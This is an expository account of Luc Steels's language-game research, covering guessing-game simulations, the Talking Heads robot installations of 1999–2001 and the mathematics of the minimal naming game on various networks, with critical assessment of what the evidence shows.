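Even agents with identical categories can misunderstand each other. In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist visiting a people whose language no outsider knows. A white rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but also "animal", "white", "furry" or "running". Pointing at the rabbit doesn't show which meaning is right, because all of these descriptions fit it. Steels notes that children face the same difficulty, which may be why a child who has just learnt "orange" will use it for a ball or a doorknob.

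Quine himself went further, arguing that pointing could never settle whether "gavagai" meant a rabbit or the connected parts of a rabbit, since one never appears without the other. The robots face a milder problem, because most of the categories they might confuse apply to different objects in at least one scene.

Saliency reduces the number of meanings a hearer has to choose among. In Steels's first guessing-game simulation, two agents received identical images and considered only the most salient channel in each scene, so a hearer that didn't know a word could usually find the speaker's meaning at the first attempt. Success approached 100% within 500 games. But saliency in this set-up works almost like a direct hint about the meaning, so Steels lowered the saliency threshold to let several channels count at once. Within a few games, the two agents disagreed about a word.

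In Game 9, the topic was a square higher up, lighter, narrower and further to the left than the rectangle beside it. The speaker categorised the square as "high up" ([vpos 0.5–1.0]) and coined the word "puxazi" for that category. The hearer did not know the word, so the speaker pointed to the square. The hearer chose the category "light" ([gray 0.0–0.5]) and stored "puxazi" with that meaning.

In Game 11 the agents swapped roles. The new speaker said "puxazi", meaning "light", about a rectangle. Its partner took the word to mean "high up" and pointed to the same rectangle, which was both light and high up. The game succeeded, so each agent raised the score of the meaning it had used, and neither could tell that the meanings differed.

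Game 14 exposed the difference. The agent that had coined the word was speaking again, and the topic was a triangle.

| Object | Vertical position | Height | Greyness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (topic) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| First rectangle | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Second rectangle | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The triangle was the highest object, so "puxazi" in the speaker's sense identified it. But in the hearer's sense the word fit both the triangle and the second rectangle, which were both light, so the hearer could not tell which one the speaker meant. The game failed and the speaker pointed to the triangle. Greyness could not distinguish the triangle, but height, vertical position and horizontal position could, so the hearer considered those channels. It chose height and stored "tall" as a second meaning of "puxazi".

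The failure therefore revealed the misunderstanding without correcting it. The hearer could have chosen vertical position and learnt the speaker's meaning, but it had no reason to prefer that choice. The hearer already had another word for "tall", so its wrong guess created a synonym as well as an ambiguity.

Repeated use eventually settled the meaning of "puxazi". By Game 25 the agent that had coined the word had also picked up the meaning "light", with a score of 0.2, while its score for a competing meaning based on vertical position was zero. Its partner then used the word for a light rectangle, and both agents' scores for "light" rose to 0.3. After 30 games one agent still gave "tall" a small score. After 200 games the word had lost its inventor's original meaning and only "light" was left. Both agents used a different word, "rugomoto", for [vpos 0.5–1.0].

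Among Steels's 1997 agents, by contrast, the speaker pointed before it spoke, and the hearer stored an unknown word with every meaning that fitted the topic. This avoids discarding the right meaning at the start but leaves the hearer with more wrong ones to eliminate. Steels found that two of these agents, too, could attach different meanings to the same word without noticing until a new object made the difference matter.

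### How words affect categories

Categories determine which words an agent can use, but words also affect which categories it chooses. Each agent scores a category by the fraction of games that succeeded when it used that category as the meaning of a word. Games succeed more often when the category has a widely understood word, so the category's score rises and the agent becomes more likely to choose it again.

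In game 4 of the "puxazi" series, the topic was a rectangle shorter and darker than the triangle beside it. The speaker could have used either category, but it had a word for "short" ("mibati") and none for "dark", so it chose "short". The game succeeded, which strengthened both the word and the category and made the agent more likely to notice shortness in later scenes. Steels points out that a category that never acquires a word risks being pruned. In this run, "dark" got a word, "xubevilo", within 30 games.

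An agent's vocabulary therefore affects which differences it uses to tell objects apart, and its partners' vocabularies affect its own. This is how two agents that grew their trees separately can come to rely on the same categories, although neither can inspect the other's. According to Steels, agents that share only an environment end up with different categories, and feedback from words makes agents' categories more alike.

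The link operates throughout these simulations, so they can't show how similar the agents' categories would have become without it.

### Ten agents and a lasting confusion

With two agents, a new word reaches the whole population as soon as the hearer stores it. Steels next tried ten agents and at first let them use only the most salient channel. Within 140 games they had coined four different words for "dark". "Notabefe" and "faluleru" competed for some time, and most agents involved understood both, so their games seldom failed. "Faluleru" happened to come up slightly more often, and by 2,000 games it had displaced the other three.

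The harder test used ten agents and several salient channels, so synonyms and ambiguities arose together. It lasted 20,000 games, or about 4,000 per agent. Communicative success rose steadily, and the group agreed on words for most of the broad categories. The words for left, right, light, dark, thin, wide and both halves of the vertical scale each averaged a score of 1.00 across the ten agents, and the word for "short" reached 0.94.

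"Tall" and "large" were the exceptions. The group had two main words for them, "texiraxi" and "wixizode", and the agents disagreed about which was which. The numbers of agents that gave each meaning the higher score were:

| Word | "Tall" | "Large" | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "texiraxi" | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| "wixizode" | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Game 10,008 shows why the confusion lasted. The topic was a square that was taller, wider and larger than the circle beside it. The speaker said "wixizode", meaning "tall". The hearer took it to mean "large" and pointed to the square, so the game succeeded. The hearer then raised its score for "large" and lowered its scores for the word's other meanings, including "tall". This scoring usually removes ambiguity, but here it increased the two agents' disagreement about what the word meant.

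Steels's explanation is that the scenes did not separate the two categories often enough. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the heights and widths of two rectangles are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the taller one also has the larger area three times out of four. For two unrelated channels, such as height and greyness, the taller one would also be the greyer one only half the time. With two squares or two circles, the taller one is always larger. Steels adds that French uses one word, *grand*, for both ideas. Steels and colleagues saw something similar in the later robot runs, where "bozopite" meant "large" to some agents and "wide" to others until one meaning prevailed.

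Finally, Steels added an eleventh agent with no words or categories. As in the naming game, the few words it coined soon died out. After 500 more games, about 100 of which involved the newcomer, it used "texiraxi" for "tall" and "wixizode" for "large", as most of the group did. Steels infers that newcomers can make a vocabulary more coherent, because they are most likely to pick up the words they hear most often. One newcomer in one run is weak evidence, and this one also mistook "fumetese", the group's word for a vertical position, to mean "thin".

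## What the Talking Heads runs produced, 1999–2001

In most of Steels's simulations, both agents received the same image, but two cameras a metre apart always capture slightly different ones. A test in which two agents played 500 games through real cameras shows how much a small difference can matter.

In Game 128 the speaker coined "bagaxe", meaning "very left", for a rectangle at the far left of the board. The rectangle appeared slightly wider in the hearer's camera image, which made its size stand out more than its position, so the hearer stored "bagaxe" as "large". In Game 127 the agents already agreed that "puxedu" meant "green", but the speaker had detected one green object and the hearer had detected two. The game failed, and the hearer added "wide" as a second meaning of "puxedu", even though it had understood the word correctly. The two agents still built a shared vocabulary, though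 their games occasionally failed afterward.

### Robots in public

The first public run began in June 1999 at Laboratorium, an exhibition of art and science in Antwerp that drew 8,000 visitors. Steels's group also set up a pair of cameras at its laboratory in Brussels and another at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris.

While two agents used a site's cameras, the others waited in its computer. When an agent finished its games, the software sent it over the Internet to a central server and on to the next site on its route. Agents therefore played with new partners and saw new boards, but two agents could play together only at the same site. A game took about a minute, mostly because the cameras had to move and the computer spoke the words aloud.

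Anyone could create an agent on the project's website, name it and choose its route. When the agent returned, its owner could look at pictures from its games and teach it a word for an object in one of them. The website did not show which category the agent had used, because the team wanted users to learn the language for themselves. A user who typed "green" under a picture of a green triangle could not know whether the agent had picked out the triangle by its colour or its position.

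### The first week

Steels reprints the team's emails from the first days. The system opened on 24 June, and within a day a user had sent out an agent whose route listed cities but not how many games to play. The error eventually froze the Paris computer with three agents on it. One left seconds before the crash, and Angus McIntyre, who had designed the software that moved agents around, tried to restore the others by editing the database.

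By 28 June the machines were running, but the agents in Paris failed most of their games. Steels found several causes. The cameras were badly calibrated, so agents misread where their partners were pointing. The agents also treated patches of reflected light as objects. The boards were so crowded that he wrote that even people "would not be able to play the game". The agents reacted to failure by dividing their categories more and more finely, and he suspected they were coining a word for every division.

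The next day Steels and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan found a serious bug. After a failed game, the hearer has to work out which object the speaker is pointing to, and that part of the program did not work at all. A second bug distorted some of the measurements. The team paused the Paris and Brussels sites to fix the code.

That evening the agents in Paris began to build a successful vocabulary, and Steels titled his email "There is hope for robokind". By 30 June the agents had words for left, right, up and down. Kant, a new agent of Kaplan's, rose to the top of the speakers' ranking after only a few games, because it could learn words that already worked. The system needed constant attention until the middle of July.

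The bug accidentally tested Steels's claim that hearers must find out what the speaker meant when a game fails. But the team improved the lighting, simplified the scenes and repaired the code within about two days, so the effect of the repair is hard to separate from the effects of the other changes.

### The vocabulary of 1999

In *Dynamiques de l'auto-organisation lexicale* (1999), Kaplan counted what the agents had produced after two months. Steels and colleagues later gave totals for the full four months.

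| | First two months | Full four months |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Over 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Agents | Over 600 | Just under 2,000 |
| Words | Over 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Categories | About 250 | 500 |

Up to 1,400 agents joined after Kaplan's count, but the number of words rose by less than 2,000. The first 600 agents had accumulated about ten words each, while the later ones added fewer than two each. Most latecomers therefore seem to have learnt existing words, as newcomers did in the simulations. But some may have coined few words because they barely played, since Steels mentions that some users launched agents and then neglected them.

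Steels puts the success rate for roughly the first 200,000 games at 70 to 80%, with occasional crashes when something went wrong at a site. Kaplan puts it at 50 to 80% for the same period. A hearer pointing at random in a scene with three objects would succeed a third of the time, so the words were clearly useful. But success stayed well below the near-perfect levels of the simulations. Kaplan attributes the fluctuations to the flow of new agents, the number of different agents playing and changes to the boards.

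Most of the 8,000 words were short-lived. About 100 formed a core vocabulary, and eight of those made up some 80% of all the words used:

| Meaning | Word | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "gorewa" | Agents |
| Bottom | "down" | Users |
| Left | "wogglesplat" | Users |
| Right | "sesubipu" | Agents |
| Red | "rouge" | Users |
| Green | "kazozo" | Agents |
| Blue | "wegirira" | Agents |
| Light | "empty" | Users |

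Kaplan confirms the origins of "sesubipu", "kazozo", "down" and "rouge". The other origins are inferences from the form of each word. Agents built words from simple syllables, as in "gorewa", and "wogglesplat" does not fit that pattern.

If this is right, people supplied half of the most successful words. The run therefore shows a mixed population settling on one set of words from many candidates, regardless of who proposed them. Unlike the simulations, it doesn't show robots creating a vocabulary on their own.

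Steels and colleagues argue that positions and basic colours came to dominate because words for them work in more conditions. "Left" works almost anywhere, but a word for a subtle shade works only while the light stays the same, and the light changes with the camera's angle, so such words rarely spread. This is plausible, but the team had also chosen the scenes. After the failures in June, Steels asked all the sites for simple, clear boards, and he praises one layout for its good examples of up, down, left, right and different colours. Agents looking at such boards would have needed words for those categories anyway.

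### "Wogglesplat", "down" and "bozopite"

"Wogglesplat" faced strong competition at first. A chart covering 90,000 games shows 28 words that agents used for the left edge of the image. Users had taught some agents "gauche", French for "left", and others "links", the German and Dutch word. The agents knew no French, so "gauche" had no advantage from being a real word for "left". The chart also includes "red" and "yellow", which Steels attributes to hearers that guessed the wrong meaning. New words kept appearing, but "wogglesplat" became dominant and remained so.

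Words could also change meaning. Kaplan describes how "down" first referred mainly to the lower half of the scene and then narrowed to the bottom quarter, while "center" took over for objects in the rest of the lower half. Late in the two months, the team greatly simplified the board in Paris, and the broad meaning of "down" became useful again and overtook the narrow one. Both meanings survived because they seldom led agents to different choices.

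The agents had more trouble agreeing on whether "bozopite" meant "large" or "wide", because large objects are often wide too. According to Steels and colleagues, the agents settled on "large" once they saw scenes that distinguished the two.

In two other accounts, both meanings persisted. Kaplan reports that they coexisted after about 190,000 games, and *Comment les robots construisent leur monde*, Kaplan and Steels's French summary of the project, says that some robots still meant "large" and others "wide" at the end of the experiment. The accounts are compatible if "large" became the more common meaning without eliminating the other. Kaplan and Steels add that settling the question would have required showing the robots tall, narrow objects. They also point out the same split between English "large", which refers to overall size, and French "large", which means "wide".

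### The difficult run of 2000

The team restarted the experiment without the old vocabulary in late January 2000, as part of an exhibition called N01SE. There were cameras in Cambridge and London. Brussels, Paris, Tokyo and later Amsterdam also took part. This time no stable vocabulary appeared for weeks. On 1 March, McIntyre told users that success rates were very low.

Steels and colleagues attribute the difference between the 1999 and 2000 runs to the number of agents. In 1999 the population grew gradually, and a solid vocabulary was in place after a week. In 2000 a very large population arrived early, and many agents coined their own words before any word had spread. The agents also had to share a few cameras, so each played fewer games and had less chance to learn from the others.

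This explanation is consistent with Steels's naming-game simulations, in which the vocabulary collapsed when a new agent joined every 50 games and none left. But underground trains near the London gallery also shook the cameras out of alignment every few minutes, so agents there pointed to the wrong objects and sometimes looked at different parts of the scene. In his book, Steels calls camera alignment the major problem. McIntyre also reported bugs in the agents' learning. It is impossible to tell from this run how much of the failure was due to the influx alone.

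Some users then discovered that they could impose a vocabulary. A group, mostly students at the University of Hull, taught their agents the same words and sent them all to Paris, where conditions were most stable. One of them wrote that at one point 16 of the 20 agents there were theirs, and that nine of their words had reached the top twenty. Another thought that a group with more than 60% of the agents at a site could teach its words to the rest without being much affected itself, but nobody tested that threshold.

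Other users taught their agents obscenities, which spread like any other words. The installations were in public places that schoolchildren visited, so the team paused the run, removed the offensive words and added rules to stop a small group from having too much influence. Some users responded by attacking the servers.

The episode only weakly supports Steels's conclusion that a shared language cannot develop without empathy, respect and a common purpose. The agents never stopped cooperating, and he acknowledges that the students' plan for Paris worked just as expected from the system's design. The episode does show that people coordinated this run, since users organised campaigns for particular words and the team deleted other words.

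Steels and colleagues report that a language eventually emerged before the run ended in August. From April the project also had cameras at the Palais de la Découverte, a science museum in Paris, where an estimated 300,000 people saw them. Steels recalls that conditions there were much more relaxed and the results more interesting.

### How "fepi" displaced "xu"

So much changed at once in the public runs that it was hard to explain why a particular word won. Steels and Kaplan (1999), in *Collective Learning and Semiotic Dynamics*, also studied such changes in the laboratory, where they could control what the agents saw. In one series, twenty agents took turns in a single pair of robots and could use only colour and brightness. The experimenters added objects every 5,000 games, then left the board unchanged for the last 15,000 of 35,000 games.

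The agents had a working vocabulary within 1,000 games. Each addition to the board lowered their success, but they recovered more easily over time because they already had categories and words that fitted many of the new objects.

In game 328 an agent coined "fepi" for a green object called O3. The word covered greenness values from 0.25 to 0.5. Most agents already used "xu" for that range, so "fepi" had no success at first. After about game 5,000, "xu" declined, and by game 10,000 it had disappeared. "Fepi" became the general word for this green.

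The change began when a second green object appeared on the board. This must have been O5, the slightly less green of the two, although Steels writes that it was O3. An agent had already coined "fepi" for O3 in game 328, and Steels's chart of the words for O3 shows "xu" dominating from the start.

| Word | Greenness | Fits O3 | Fits O5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "xu" | 0.25–0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| "fepi" | 0.25–0.5 | Yes | Yes |
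| "pasi" | 0.375–0.5 | Yes | No |
| "rimebi" | 0.25–0.375 | No | Yes |

Agents needed a narrower word when both objects were in view, and they used "pasi" and "rimebi". A general word for green was still enough when only one of the objects was in view, and "xu" could have kept that role, so the need for narrower words does not explain why it disappeared.

Steels's answer is that "xu" was more ambiguous. Some agents also used it for a narrow range of redness or blueness, and as long as O3 was the only green object, all of these meanings picked out O3. "Fepi" had other meanings too, but agents hardly ever used them.

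The rules of the guessing game suggest how this could have weakened "xu". Suppose both green objects are on the board and the speaker wants to talk about O3. The broad green category fits both objects, so the speaker will not choose it, but it may choose O3's particular level of redness and say "xu". A hearer that takes "xu" to mean green then finds two possible objects, so the game fails and the hearer lowers its score for "xu" as a word for green. "Fepi" would have been involved in fewer of these failures because agents seldom used it for anything but green.

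This reconstruction fits what Steels reports, but it concerns one word in one series. A rerun in which "xu" had no extra meanings would test it. The same series also shows that a widely used word can still lose, since "xu" was the more popular word until a change in the surroundings exposed a disagreement that had not shown up in earlier games.

Steels saw a similar change of meaning in another group of twenty agents. Their word "va" had three competing meanings after about 1,000 games: a shade of blue, a low level of red and a vertical position. All three identified the same object until game 3,000, when a new scene made one of them useless. The meaning based on position disappeared, and the one based on red became dominant.

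### Did the agents come to share categories?

Agents can agree on words and still choose different categories for the same object. Steels measures agreement on categories, or coherence, by finding how often agents used the most common category for each object in a scene, then averaging the results. If agents picked out a red square as "red" six times and as "left" four times, coherence for that square would be 0.6.

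In a group of ten agents, this coherence rose to about 75% over 5,000 games, while the agents' ability to tell objects apart approached 100%. Steels did not expect full agreement, because several categories usually work equally well. He takes the rise as evidence that language had brought the agents' categories closer together.

The result does not establish this because it includes no comparison with agents that had no language. The rise could have come from the agents' identical sensors, similar surroundings and fixed category boundaries. In his caption, Steels calls the 5,000 games discrimination games, which agents play alone and without words. If the caption is accurate, language played no part in the 75%. Steels also accepts that the agents had too few channels for a proper test, since agents with few ways to describe an object will often choose the same way by chance.

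Kaplan and Steels write that robots that develop categories separately usually end up with different systems. One might rely mostly on position and another on colour, and both would work. Communication then pushes the robots towards similar categories. With only two robots and one board, the agreement is partial, because some differences in meaning cause no communication failures until the robots encounter new objects or sites. Kaplan and Steels also report that, as newcomers joined, the population favoured categories that were simple, general and easy to learn.

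They report that about twenty words in the shared vocabulary had fairly uniform meanings across the robots, but stress that the categories never became identical. They give no figures comparing robots with and without communication. The public runs make it plausible that language aligned the agents' categories, but do not measure its effect.

### Which conditions mattered?

Steels and colleagues drew up a list of conditions that they considered crucial for a vocabulary to form. The evidence for them varies.

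| Condition | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate and follow a common script | None; the team programmed it in |
| Agents can communicate without words, for example by pointing | Simulations and misaligned cameras |
| Agents form similar categories | Comparisons with other ways of forming categories |
| Agents recognise and repeat words reliably | Simulations |
| Agents remember which word-meaning pairs work best | Simulations of different learning rules |
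| Membership of the group is fairly stable | Simulations |
| The group is small at first | The runs of 1999 and 2000 |
| The surroundings are fairly stable and include simple scenes | Experience with scenes that were too complex |

The simulations of pointing used twenty agents, ten meanings and a randomness factor, where 0 means perfectly accurate pointing. No vocabulary formed at 0.7, but one did at 0, and success stayed very high when the factor was then raised back to 0.7. Once the agents knew the words, they could usually find the right object without relying on pointing. Errors in transmitting the words had a similar effect. With an error rate of 0.5, the agents could not build a vocabulary, but they could keep using an existing one with a modest loss of success.

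The real robots were less resilient, and misaligned cameras could destroy an existing vocabulary. This is probably because a misaligned camera can repeat the same mistake in game after game, whereas random errors point to different objects each time and partly cancel out. A misaligned camera may also show its agent a different part of the board, so that even an agent that knows the word cannot find the right object.

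In Steels's naming-game runs, the vocabulary stayed unchanged when a newcomer replaced one of the twenty agents every 100 games. In another simulation, a newcomer replaced an agent every ten games, and the vocabulary collapsed. At that rate, an agent would have played about 20 games on average before leaving, compared with 200 at the slower rate.

The requirement for similar categories is the least certain entry in the table. All the Talking Heads had the same sensors and formed categories in the same way. Steels and colleagues mention other researchers' experiments in which robots with significantly different designs developed a common vocabulary, so the requirement may be less strict. However, those robots had very few words and categories, which made meanings easy to guess.

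Steels and colleagues also argue that the same conditions must have held when human language began. But a different design might not need those conditions, and Steels's claim about his five ingredients has the same weakness.

The claims about what a group does not need are better supported, since a single success without something proves that a group can manage without it. Most games succeeded even though the agents had no model of what other agents were thinking, no access to each other's meanings and no complete agreement on words. No agent had an overview of the language either, but the evidence that a group can manage without one comes mainly from the simulations and laboratory series, because in the public runs people chose the scenes, taught words and sometimes removed them.

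Steels calls the project a success and says that its mechanisms for forming words and categories worked as expected, but he regrets that keeping the installations going "prevented us from doing more adequate data gathering and analysis". The team never repeated a public run under the same conditions, so the 1999 vocabulary, in which "wogglesplat" meant "left", comes from a single run.

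## The minimal naming game and its mathematics

Baronchelli, Steels and three other researchers, mostly physicists, designed a game simple enough to run a million times on a computer, unlike the public Talking Heads installations. They introduced it in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), and it has become known as the minimal naming game.

The agents have a single object to name. Each keeps an *inventory*, a plain list of words for that object with no scores attached, and every inventory starts empty. A game runs as follows:

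1. The program draws two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a word at random from its inventory and says it. If its inventory is empty, it invents a word.
3. If the hearer's inventory contains that word, the game succeeds and both agents delete all their other words.
4. If not, the game fails and the hearer adds the word to its inventory.

### Four agents by hand

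Four agents can reach agreement in seven games:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Words held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | "wabo" (new) | Failure | wabo | wabo | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | "lu" (new) | Failure | wabo | wabo | lu | lu | 4 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | "wabo" | Failure | wabo | wabo | lu, wabo | lu | 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | "lu" | Failure | wabo, lu | wabo | lu, wabo | lu | 6 |
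| 5 | 3 to 1 | "lu" | Success | lu | wabo | lu | lu | 4 |
| 6 | 1 to 2 | "lu" | Failure | lu | wabo, lu | lu | lu | 5 |
| 7 | 2 to 4 | "lu" | Success | lu | lu | lu | lu | 4 |

After game 4, three agents knew each word, so neither had a lead. In game 5, agent 3 could just as well have said "wabo", which agent 1 also knew. Three agents would then have held only "wabo", and "lu" would have been more likely to disappear. Game 7 also depended on chance, because if agent 2 had said "wabo", agent 4 would have added it and both words would have stayed in use.

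The last column rises to six and then falls to four, one word per agent. Large populations follow the same course, but with a much higher peak.

### Invention, spread and sudden agreement

*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) follows one population of 10,000 agents. The number of words in memory peaked after 620,000 games, and the agents reached consensus after 1.3 million. By then each agent had played about 260 games.

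Agents stop inventing words early on. An agent can invent a word only in its first game, because it always leaves that game with a word in its inventory. It has an even chance of being the speaker in that game, so a population of *N* agents invents *N*/2 words on average, or about 5,000 here.

These words then spread through failed games. A hearer seldom has the speaker's word in its inventory, and most early successes come from pairs that have already met. After *t* games the success rate is about 3*t*/*N*², so with 1,000 agents, about 97% of games still fail after 10,000 have been played. Inventories keep growing, and to an observer the group seems to make no progress.

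But the inventories are also starting to overlap. A common word is more likely than a rare one to be in the hearer's inventory, and each time it succeeds, both agents delete its competitors. Eventually one word becomes much more common than the rest, and the success rate rises sharply towards 100%. This produces the S-shaped curve that Steels had noticed in his larger groups.

The final jump takes a number of games proportional to *N*¹·²⁵, while the whole process takes a number proportional to *N*¹·⁵. In a population 16 times larger, the jump therefore takes half as large a share of the total. The 2006 paper derives this from the rate at which agents delete the losing words, but it relies on an exponent measured in simulations, so the explanation is only partial.

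Individual runs varied considerably around the average. In ten runs with 100,000 agents, the agents within each population settled on their final word at roughly the same time, but some populations did so much later than others. The time of the peak in memory was a poor predictor of when a run would end.

Words invented earlier were more likely to win. Across 100,000 runs with 1,000 agents, a word invented 150 games later than another was about 37% as likely to win, and the advantage of early words was greater in larger populations. Agreement doesn't require a head start, though, because the population still settled on one word when the experimenters gave every agent a different word at the outset.

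### Why the peak grows as *N*¹·⁵

Memory peaks when the words that agents add in failed games balance the words they delete in successful ones. Suppose that each agent holds *x* words at that point, and that all *N*/2 words are equally common. The chance that the hearer knows the speaker's word is then

*q* = *x* / (*N*/2) = 2*x*/*N*

A failure adds one word to the population's memory. A success removes all but one word from two inventories, or 2(*x* − 1) words. The two effects balance when

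1 − *q* = 2(*x* − 1)*q*

For a large population this simplifies to 1 ≈ 4*x*²/*N*, so *x* ≈ √*N*/2. With 10,000 agents, each would hold about 50 words at the peak and 1% of games would succeed. In 100 games, 99 failures would add 99 words, and the single success would delete 98.

All the agents together would hold *N* × √*N*/2 words, which is *N*¹·⁵/2. Since nearly every game before the peak fails and adds a word, reaching it takes a similar number of games. For 10,000 agents this comes to 500,000, not far from the 620,000 in the simulation. The factor of one half is rough because some words are much more common than others, but simulations of many population sizes confirm the exponent of 1.5.

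Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels offer a looser argument for the time to consensus. An agent with dozens of words can drop to one only through a successful game, so every agent needs at least one success after the peak. The chance that a given agent plays in a given game is proportional to 1/*N*, and the success rate stays near 1/√*N* for a long time after the peak. An agent therefore waits roughly *N*¹·⁵ games for a success. The last agent to succeed should wait longer by a factor of log *N*, which is too small to detect in these simulations.

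They tested this reasoning on a population that began with only two words, each known to half the agents. Games often succeed from the start in that case, so this reasoning implies *N* log *N* games, and the simulation results matched.

A separate argument shows that a finite population always reaches agreement eventually. From any state, one agent could by chance speak twice to each of the others and say the same word every time. A hearer that did not know the word would learn it the first time and delete all its other words the second time. This sequence takes 2(*N* − 1) games and has some probability *p* above zero, so the chance that the group has still not agreed after *k* stretches of that length is at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which tends to zero as *k* grows. The proof is rigorous, but *p* is so small that the bound gives no useful estimate of how long agreement takes.

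### Units of time

All these figures are counts of single games. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) and *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* (Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues) also count single games. Other researchers divide the number of games by the population size, which makes the same process look much faster.

For this reason, Lu, Korniss and Szymanski, in *Naming Games in Spatially-Embedded Random Networks*, give the time to consensus as √*N* instead of *N*¹·⁵. In their simulations a speaker addresses all its neighbours at once, and they measure time in broadcasts per agent. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, treat *N* games as one unit of time. Their time of ln *N* to resolve two evenly matched words is therefore *N* ln *N* games,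 as in the two-word test above.

Larger populations take longer to reach consensus, whichever unit is used. Doubling the population multiplies the total number of games by 2.8 and the number each agent plays by 1.4. The 2006 paper presents its sharp final transition as an explanation of how human language can scale up to very large populations, but this is too optimistic for a population in which anyone can talk to anyone. The transition is sharp only relative to the whole process, which gets longer as the population grows. By the estimate above, each member of a population of a million would at some point have to remember about 500 names for one object.

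### Why random choice works here

Agents in the minimal game choose their words at random, and their vocabularies always converge, although Steels reported that vocabularies do not converge under random choice. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels acknowledge that random choice and the lack of scores "expressly violate the fundamental ingredients of earlier models".

The two results are compatible because agents in the minimal game delete words. Steels's agents kept every word they stored, so no game would make an agent that ignored its scores less likely to repeat a losing word. In the minimal game, an agent deletes all its other words after a success, so its next "random" choice can only be the word that succeeded. It chooses among several words again only if it hears a new one.

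Deletion can be seen as an extreme form of lateral inhibition, since a single success removes a word's competitors instead of weakening them. Random choice therefore prevents agreement only among agents that never forget a word. A group needs some way to stop using less successful words, and either scores or deletion can do this.

### When agents fail to delete

If deletion can replace scores in producing agreement, weakening it should eventually prevent agreement. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues tested this in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* by adding one parameter, β. After a success, both agents delete their other words with probability β and otherwise keep them all. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary minimal game. At β = 0 agents never delete words, so every agent ends up holding every word and choosing among them at random, the failure Steels described.

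Consensus becomes unstable when β falls below 1/3. The reason is easiest to see in a population where almost everyone knows only "lu" and a few agents know both "lu" and "wabo". A bilingual agent will nearly always play with someone who knows only "lu", and one of three things then happens:

| The bilingual agent | Share of games | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| hears "lu" | 1/2 | It drops "wabo" with probability β |
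| says "lu" | 1/4 | It drops "wabo" with probability β |
| says "wabo" | 1/4 | Its partner becomes bilingual |

On average, each game removes 3β/4 bilingual agents and adds 1/4. "Wabo" dies out if removals exceed additions, which happens when β is greater than 1/3. In the ordinary game, where β = 1, removals exceed additions by three to one, so an established word can easily survive an occasional rival.

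Below the threshold, two words coexist. Individual agents keep changing their inventories, but the overall shares stay about the same. At β = 1/4, the equations give 23% of agents who know only "lu", 23% who know only "wabo" and 53% who know both. The paper's general formula gives other figures because it has a coefficient of 17 where the equations lead to 9. As β falls further, three words can survive, then four, and the number rises exponentially. A finite population could still reach consensus by chance at any β above zero, but a large one is very unlikely to do so in any reasonable time.

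The same calculation applies when only one of the two players deletes. If only hearers delete, a bilingual agent drops "wabo" in half of its games and spreads it in a quarter, so consensus is still stable. If only speakers delete, it drops "wabo" in a quarter of its games and spreads it in a quarter, so the group is exactly at the threshold. Baronchelli's simulations match these results. When only hearers delete, the time to consensus grows with population size as in the ordinary game, but when only speakers delete, agreement takes significantly longer. De Vylder similarly found that scored agents adapted faster when they learnt only as hearers.

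### Who can talk to whom

In the game described so far, any agent can meet any other, which is unrealistic for a large population. Physicists have therefore placed agents on networks where each plays only with its neighbours. The table shows how the time to consensus and the peak memory grow with population size, leaving out constant factors.

| Structure | Games to consensus | Games per agent | Peak words per agent |
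|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can meet | *N*¹·⁵ | √*N* | √*N* |
| Line | *N*³ | *N*² | Does not grow |
| Square grid | *N*² | *N* | Does not grow |
| Small-world and other irregular networks | About *N*¹·⁴ | About *N*⁰·⁴ | Does not grow |

For 1,000 agents, *N*¹·⁵ is about 32,000 and *N*³ is a billion.

Agents on a line agree with their neighbours almost at once, but this local agreement slows them down later. In *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues describe how the line breaks up into many small clusters, each with its own word. Every game inside a cluster succeeds, so change happens only at the boundaries between clusters, where agents still hear an unfamiliar word. These boundaries stay narrow. The researchers calculated that two neighbouring clusters touch directly 59% of the time, and that a single agent who knows both words stands between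 them 34% of the time. Simulations gave 58% and 34%.

Neither word has an advantage, so the boundary drifts left and right at random. When two boundaries meet, the cluster between them disappears and the remaining ones are larger. A random drift covers a distance proportional to the square root of the time, so after *t* games a typical cluster is √(*t*/*N*) agents long. Consensus requires a cluster of length *N*, so *t* must be about *N*³. On a square grid a cluster only has to be √*N* agents wide, and the same calculation gives *N*². In *d* dimensions the exponent is 1 + 2/*d*, up to four dimensions, where it reaches the 1.5 of a fully mixed population. The text of Baronchelli's introduction and the review by Castellano and colleagues both mistakenly give it as 1 + 1/*d*, but Baronchelli's table has 1 + 2/*d*, and so does *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020).

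A few long-distance links are enough to remove most of the delay. To build a small-world network, an experimenter starts with a regular arrangement and redirects each link to a random agent with probability *p*. *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks* shows that clusters at first grow as they do on a line. After roughly *N*/*p*² games, they are about 1/*p* agents long, or about 100 agents if one link in a hundred is a shortcut. A typical cluster then contains a shortcut, and words begin to spread to distant parts of the network. From there, agreement is nearly as fast as in a mixed population, but agents never have to remember many words because each hears only a few neighbours.

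Dall'Asta and colleagues found the same combination on random networks and on networks with a few very well-connected agents, or hubs. A hub hears words from many parts of the network, and its peak memory grows with the square root of its number of neighbours. Hubs mostly listen if the program picks a speaker first and then one of its neighbours as hearer. Picking the hearer first makes hubs speak more often, so their words reach many other agents and the population agrees sooner.

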